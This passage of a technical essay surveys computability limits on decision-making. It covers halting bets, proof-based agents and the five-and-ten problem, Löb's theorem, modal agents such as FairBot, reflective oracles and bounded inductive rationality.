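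This problem is circular because each player's forecast affects an act that the other is trying to forecast. But the circularity prevents correct prediction only when the players are also uncertain about payoffs. If the prize were always one dollar and both players knew it, each could correctly predict that the other would toss a fair coin. Nothing in the problem is uncomputable, so an oracle wouldn't help.

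If each player in matching pennies forecasts the other's next move from how often the other has shown heads in the past, and responds to that forecast, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium. An observer can then represent their play as a chance node with stable long-run frequencies, even though the players' own forecasts of the next move keep failing.

### Two arguments that claim more

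The online post *All (Non-Trivial) Decisions Are Undecidable* tries to derive undecidability from three assumptions: running a decision algorithm takes time and resources, a Turing machine can run any such algorithm, and the decider always lacks some relevant information. An optimal algorithm must therefore include a rule for when to stop deliberating. The post appeals to "the same logic that underlies the halting problem" and concludes that every algorithm stops at the wrong point in some situation.

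The argument for undecidability lacks a reduction, a method for turning any halting question into a decision problem whose solution would answer it. The agent's lack of information can't replace this step. If two situations look identical to the agent but have different ideal stopping points, any rule will be wrong in at least one of them, even if the agent has a halting oracle. This is ordinary uncertainty, which decision trees handle with chance nodes. The agent who could take a safe act or first pay for an analysis met all three assumptions, yet a small tree was enough to show that she should do the analysis.

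The assumption about cost also prevents a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose an agent wins a prize of 10 if a program halts, and each step of running it costs 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the cost equals the prize, so running the program for 1,000 steps is enough to find the ideal stopping point. If the program halts before then, the ideal is to stop when it does. Otherwise, the ideal is never to start. The problem becomes undecidable again if the costs shrink so fast that their total stays below the prize, for example if step n costs 2⁻ⁿ, because running the program is then worthwhile exactly when it halts. But the post's first assumption rules out such costs, since they soon become negligible.

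The title also recalls Rice's theorem, which says that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable. But most decisions aren't questions about what an arbitrary program computes, and finite trees with fractions as payoffs are a large, non-trivial class that is decidable. In a commenter's better argument, God shows you a random Turing machine, asks whether it halts, and sends you to heaven or hell depending on your answer. This is the halting bet, which does reduce the halting problem to choosing the best option. It supports the weaker claim that no algorithm chooses the best option in every decision problem, if the problems include bets on arbitrary programs.

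*A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* considers bets on whether a given program halts. A rational agent chooses the best option, so she gives the correct answer whenever it pays more. One could then use her to answer every halting question. Since no algorithm can do that, no algorithm is perfectly rational.

This reduction is valid. For any program that answers every halting bet, one can construct a bet that it loses. The bet is on whether a second program halts. The second program runs the first on the second program's own text, then halts if the answer is "runs forever" and loops if the answer is "halts".

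The weak point in the post's argument is its use of the word "rational". An agent who loses a bet on a fair coin hasn't chosen irrationally. Neither has an agent who does her best with a program that nobody understands, unless rationality requires her to know everything that follows from what she knows. Savage's theory does require this, as his example of the digit of π shows. According to Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), the usual economic model does too, because one of its hidden assumptions is that the decision maker has an unlimited ability to calculate. The post is right about rationality in that sense. If a theory allows uncertainty about logic and mathematics, the post proves only that a computable agent can't always pick the option that is in fact best.

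In reply, a commenter mentions Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, which considers limit-computable agents. Such an agent may revise its answer, as long as it eventually settles on one. For a halting bet, it can start with "runs forever" and switch if it sees the program halt. It ends up with the right answer for every program, but when that answer is "runs forever", it can never be sure that it won't have to switch later.

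Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the larger claim that every truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its own future behaviour. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states, generates some of its actions from them, and can read and change its environment. The proof constructs an agent that uses its environment as the memory of a universal computer, which shows at most that some autonomous agents can do this. A thermostat with a timer also seems to meet the definition, and its behaviour in a simple room is easy to compute. The theorem also requires the agent to aim at arbitrary goals, but if those goals include simulating a universal computer, this requirement assumes most of what Azadi sets out to prove.

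### What undecidability means for a tree

Every decision problem described in these theorems has a correct tree. Each halting bet has one with a payoff of 1 on the winning branch. Rabin's game has an infinite one, in which player II has a winning move at each of his nodes. A problem can therefore be undecidable and still be representable from outside.

Because of undecidability, if descriptions of decision problems can contain arbitrary programs, any method for turning them into trees with the correct payoffs will sometimes give a wrong tree or fail to finish. An agent who has to draw her own trees can avoid both failures by including her uncertainty in the tree. If she doesn't know whether a program halts, she can add a chance node that gives halting a probability of, say, 0.3. A bet that pays 1 if the program runs forever is then worth 0.7 to her. One of the node's two branches is impossible,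 as in Lipman's example of the 500-digit number, but she can still use the tree, provided she takes it to represent her opinions and not the mathematical facts.

The diagonal argument is a problem for a decision tree only if something in the tree depends on a forecast that the agent can defy. A tree for the contrary program can have a choice node with branches for left and right, and definite payoffs at their ends, without a forecast of what the program will do at that node. The tree does need a forecast if the payoffs depend on what a predictor expects, or if an earlier choice depends on what the program will do later. No forecast that the program can consult and then contradict will be correct.

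Physical computers are also more limited than Turing machines, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, a large enough computer could therefore decide whether any such machine halts. But a machine with only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimates, so an agent who has to bet on whether it halts may be no better off than if the question were undecidable.

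## Agents that prove or estimate facts about their own choices

An agent who can't tell whether a program will halt can add a chance node to her decision tree. This is harder when the program is the agent itself. Suppose a robot has a copy of its own source code and wants to know what each of its options would lead to. It will take only one, so the others are things that a program with this code never does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such an agent embedded because it is part of the environment it reasons about. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, but an embedded agent has only an environment that already contains its choice. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong.

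The agent could try to prove what each option leads to, ask a special kind of oracle, or learn from experience which estimates to trust.

### Choosing by proof

A proof-based agent uses a formal theory, usually Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that is rich enough to describe programs and their outputs. Let A be the agent's program and U a program for the environment, which outputs the agent's payoff and may contain A as a part. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form

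if A outputs a, then U outputs x,

and takes the act with the highest proved payoff. A program can contain a description of its own text, so these statements can refer to the agent without a regress.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) points out that nobody has to tell such an agent where it appears in its environment. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. From the text of U, it can prove that if it cooperates, so does the copy, and it gets 2. It can also prove that it gets 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates. An agent using functional decision theory needs to know what else computes its decision function, and this agent has to find that out by searching for proofs.

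The weakness comes from how a formal theory interprets "if... then" statements. Such a statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the agent doesn't output a, every statement that begins "if A outputs a" is true, whatever follows.

### Löb's theorem

One might expect a theory to trust its own proofs, so that for any statement P it could prove "if P is provable, then P is true". In the 1950s the logician Martin Löb showed that a theory can prove this only for statements that it already proves. With □ for "the theory proves that", the theorem is

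□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that the original theory doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to saying that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since "P is false" leads to a contradiction, the original theory proves P.

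Löb's theorem matters to a proof-based agent because a proof can change what the agent does. If the theory can prove that a proof of P would lead the agent to make P true, then the theory proves P.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. U outputs the amount that A takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, A spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

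The agent always takes $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems that there should be no such proof and that the agent should end up with $10. Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose the theory proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes $5.
3. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
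4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The theory can prove this, since the argument uses only the texts of A and U.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Strictly, because the search is limited, this needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

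Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although everything in it is correct. The agent turns down $10 because it has proved that taking $10 yields nothing, and that conclusion is true only because the agent turns down $10. More thought doesn't help, and the agent can't learn from experience because it never takes the $10.

The theory also proves, directly from the text of U, that if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10. Together with P, this implies that A doesn't output 10. The theory can then prove that taking $10 yields any amount, including a million dollars, so the payoff it proves for that branch gives no information about what would happen if A took the $10.

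An outside observer can easily draw the correct decision tree, even though the agent inside the problem ends up with the wrong one. The observer can replace A with a program that takes $10, run U, and see that it outputs 10. But to do so, he must already have divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work.

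The agent in the example takes $5 if it finds a proof and $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof of the right form, trying short proofs first, and takes whichever act the proof favours. It takes $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if somebody replaces U with an equivalent program that is hard to analyse, the straightforward proof gets longer, while a spurious proof that bypasses the complications can stay short.

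### Uncertainty and exploration

People often suggest that an agent should never be quite certain what it will do. If every act has positive probability, the evidential formula gives each act a value, but that value may be a bad guide. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and many kinds of harm may follow. An agent that goes left for this reason will do so even when the right path is better.

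Another suggestion is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then sometimes take the $10 and learn what happens. But this measures the effect of an unexpected act, which can differ from the effect of the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, but she wouldn't get the job if she stole regularly. The company that tested its self-driving car on randomly chosen days made the same mistake.

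### Doing what one has proved one will not do

A more direct repair is to add a top-priority rule. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some act, it takes that act at once. Vladimir Nesov, who helped develop proof-based agents, describes this as playing chicken with the universe.

If the theory is consistent, the agent never has to carry out the threat. Suppose the agent found a proof that it wouldn't take $10. It would then take $10, and this would also be provable in the theory by tracing the program's steps, so the theory would be inconsistent.

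The rule blocks the spurious proof. The theory proves from the text of U that taking $10 yields 10. If it also proved P, it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The rule would then make the agent take $10, and P would be false. A proof of P no longer makes P true, so the argument fails at its second step. The theory can now prove only a payoff of 5 for taking $5 and 10 for taking $10, so the agent takes $10.

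An outsider who assumes that the theory is consistent can prove which bill the agent takes, but the agent can't, because its theory doesn't prove its own consistency. This ignorance keeps both of the agent's branches meaningful, because if the theory could prove that the agent takes $10, it could also prove that taking $5 yields a million dollars.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that gets a similar effect without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it chose an act because it had proved that it wouldn't take that act, it would then take the act, and the theory would be inconsistent. This protection disappears when someone uses the algorithm to advise a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2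 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs "medium", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. The algorithm may then recommend "medium". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has any more options than a rock with "low" written on it.

To apply the rule in full, an agent has to check that no proof shows it won't take an act. This means searching through infinitely many proofs, which takes a halting oracle. An agent that searches for a limited time has a weaker guarantee. Garrabrant also pointed out in an online discussion in 2018 that the rule was designed for a theory that contains everything its theorems imply. A program that looks for proofs haphazardly might miss a proof of "I take 5" but find one of "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the spurious argument could use the second statement instead.

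For many acts, the agent can't prove any payoff. This happens when the outcome depends on chance, and it may happen when other agents are searching for proofs about this one. Even correct proofs can leave the agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1, though it would have been harder to exploit if it were known to be bad at predicting people.

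### Definitions with a single solution

A computer can always work out what a large class of these agents will do, even though self-reference easily leads to undecidability. Agents in this class can refer to themselves and each other only in terms of what is provable.

Logicians study such definitions in provability logic, a tool for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Its sentences combine letters, the usual connectives ("and", "not", "if") and the symbol □, which means "it is provable that". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this logic to define modal agents, whose acts depend only on what is provable about their opponents. One modal agent, FairBot, cooperates if the theory proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and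 otherwise defects.

When FairBot meets its own copy, the definition is circular. If p stands for "FairBot cooperates with its copy", it amounts to

p ↔ □p.

The circularity is harmless because of a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If p appears in its own definition only inside a □, the definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and that solution doesn't mention p. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* stresses that there is an explicit procedure for finding the solution.

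For definitions like FairBot's, one can work out what the agent does by filling in a table row by row. In row 0, every statement counts as provable, as it would be in an inconsistent theory. In each later row, a statement counts as provable if it was true in all the rows above. After finitely many rows, the entries stop changing. If the theory is sound, the final entry is what the agent does.

| Row | FairBot meets its copy | FairBot meets a program that always defects | An agent acts only if the theory doesn't prove that it acts |
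|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Doesn't act |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Acts |
| 2 and later | Cooperates | Defects | Acts |

Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with its copy, since a proof that FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. A defector can't exploit FairBot.

The agent in the last column resembles the program that runs a predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The agent acts, but the theory never proves that it does. This causes no contradiction because a theory can leave a statement unproved, whereas the predictor in the diagonal argument had to output a prediction.

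Arbital's *Provability logic* explains that the logic is decidable, although arithmetic isn't, because it allows almost no phrases like "for every number". Adding them without restriction makes the logic undecidable too. Because the language is so limited, it can't describe a bet on whether an arbitrary program halts, or a coin toss.

cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, carried the proof-searching agent over into provability logic, so that agent and environment together become a list of definitions with one joint solution. If the payoff provably depends only on the act, such an agent takes the best act, as long as its theory has a strong enough axiom about its own consistency.

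### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

A halting oracle can't predict a program that also uses the oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a kind of oracle that can, in a limited sense. The programs are ordinary ones that can also toss coins and consult the oracle. A program may name a machine M and a fraction p, and ask whether M's probability of returning 1 exceeds p. M may consult the same oracle. If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, the rules are:

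- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if it is less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of returning 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always return 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the machine would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. Because the oracle answers randomly, the machine can't prove it wrong by doing the opposite of what it predicts.

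The proof that a reflective oracle exists starts with a complete list that gives every machine a probability of returning 1 and every question a probability of a yes. Any such list can yield a revised one. Each machine's revised probability comes from running it for one step and then consulting the old list. Each revised answer comes from comparing the machine's old probability with the p in the question, and any answer is allowed if they tie. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some list is among its own permitted revisions. The freedom at ties is essential, as it was for the traveller in Damascus who became certain about whichever city looked better.

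The same freedom solves the version of Death in Damascus that had no fixed point, in which Death went to the city the agent was more likely to choose, or to Damascus in a tie. Suppose Death instead asks a reflective oracle whether her probability of choosing Aleppo exceeds one half, and goes to Aleppo if the answer is yes. If that probability is exactly one half, the oracle can answer yes with probability 0.45. Both cities then have an expected value of 4.5 for her, so she has no reason to change her probability.

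An agent with two acts needs only one question to choose between them. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the acts' consequences, on a scale from zero to one. The agent describes a machine that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds one half, which it does exactly when act 1 is better. If act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes act 0. When several such agents interact, their choices always form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. An agent's value for an act can therefore depend on which oracle everybody happens to share.

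The method assumes that the agent already has a program that computes what each act would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory here and suggest working out what would happen if someone replaced the output of the agent's decision-making part with a 0 or a 1. The oracle removes the regress of agents simulating each other, but someone still has to separate the agent from its surroundings.

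### How far such an oracle can be computed

No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle for all questions. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to answer a finite set of questions by finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game, provided the machines involved ask only questions in that set, and only a limited number of times. In general, the best possible oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate its answers ever more closely but cannot compute how close it is. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in 2016 that such oracles exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from two possible outputs to any finite number.

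Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles on a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others do. A rich set of strategies that allows this is hard to find, because the set must also contain the best responses to beliefs about the set. The strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form such a set, which includes every computable strategy. In a known repeated game, players who update their beliefs over this set come close to a Nash equilibrium. They do so even in an unknown game, and without knowing that other players exist, if each repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while.

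Foster and Young's impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it relies on changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. Here the players' beliefs depend partly on how the oracle treats programs that never halt. The oracle can therefore make two acts exactly equal in value, so that players can randomize.

Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that is uncertain of its own strategy. Like a sophisticated chooser, it forecasts its later acts from a model of itself instead of planning them, and picks the present act that looks best given the forecast. With a reflective oracle, its beliefs can give positive probability to the strategy it actually follows. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

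### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems, and doesn't require it to get any single one right. For each problem, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward, which lies between zero and one, then observes the reward it gets. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

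The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for instance all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In each problem, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in the sense of the theory if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of rewards minus promises over these tests falls without limit.

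In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, an agent that always takes $5 and estimates 0.5 is ignoring the hypothesis that taking $10 yields 1. It has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. In the long run its estimate must approach 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the $10 nearly every time. The agent can't keep believing that $10 yields nothing, because it has to try that option.

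Oesterheld and colleagues' own example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew what both options were worth would know its own choice, and would then want to choose differently. The learning agent avoids this paradox. It gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option, while the payoff from the safe option always matches the hypothesis "take the safe option, which pays 0.5", so it learns to take the safe option almost every time.

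To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks towards zero but whose total grows without limit. In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the risky option loses its whole bid each time it wins. Its allowance must then build up before it can outbid the safe hypothesis again, which takes longer and longer as the allowance shrinks. The agent therefore tests the hypothesis infinitely often, but the share of its choices spent on these tests tends to zero.

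The main guarantee is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, and efficiently compute that amount, its long-run average reward will be at least that amount. The same holds for an option whose rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. Assuming the agent can't predict remote digits of π better than chance, it learns to assign a value of one half to a bet on them that pays 1 or 0. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take only the closed box.

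The last result differs from the approach in many learning theories, where an agent should minimize regret, the difference between what it got and what another option would have given it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 but would have got 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes the second option gets 0.25 and would have got the same from the first, so its regret is zero. An agent that minimizes regret therefore takes the second option and gets 0.25 instead of 0.75.

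The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so it doesn't rule out any particular mistake, and an agent that faces a problem once can't rely on it. The agent also considers only the present reward and ignores how its choice affects later problems. It must also be slower than its hypotheses. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

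The outcome also depends on when the agents test their hypotheses. Two of these agents playing the prisoner's dilemma may settle on almost constant cooperation, or on any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the proof, each agent tests rival hypotheses only in rounds when the other defects. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 3 for defecting therefore keeps failing, even though defecting in an ordinary round of cooperation would have earned 3.

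### The list each agent ends up with

To use a tree, an agent needs its options and a value for each. In the five-and-ten problem, the different methods supply these values:

| Method | Value of taking $5 | Value of taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search alone | 5 | 0 |
| Proof search with the rule against proved choices | 5 | 10 |
| Reflective oracle | 5 | 10 |
| Bounded inductive rationality, in the long run | None required | 10 |

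The plain proof-searcher has a complete list of values, but it can't use the list, since the value for $10 is true only because it rejects the $10. Adding the rule gives it the observer's tree, with values it works out itself from the text of the environment. But no program can apply the rule in full, and the list may be empty in a problem with chance events.

An agent with a reflective oracle can handle chance and other agents like itself. It can find the value of an act as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle whether the value exceeds one threshold after another, and the values remain correct when it acts on them. But it first needs a model of what each act would cause, because the oracle supplies only the values in the decision tree, not the branches.

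Of the four agents, only the one that learns from promises both has a general guarantee and can be run as an ordinary program. It has a reliable value only for the option it takes. For the other options, it has only the promises of hypotheses, which may be false. In the adversarial offer, no value for the risky option would be correct. If the agent valued it above 0.5, it would take the option and get 0. If the agent valued it below 0.5, it would refuse the option, which would then pay 1.
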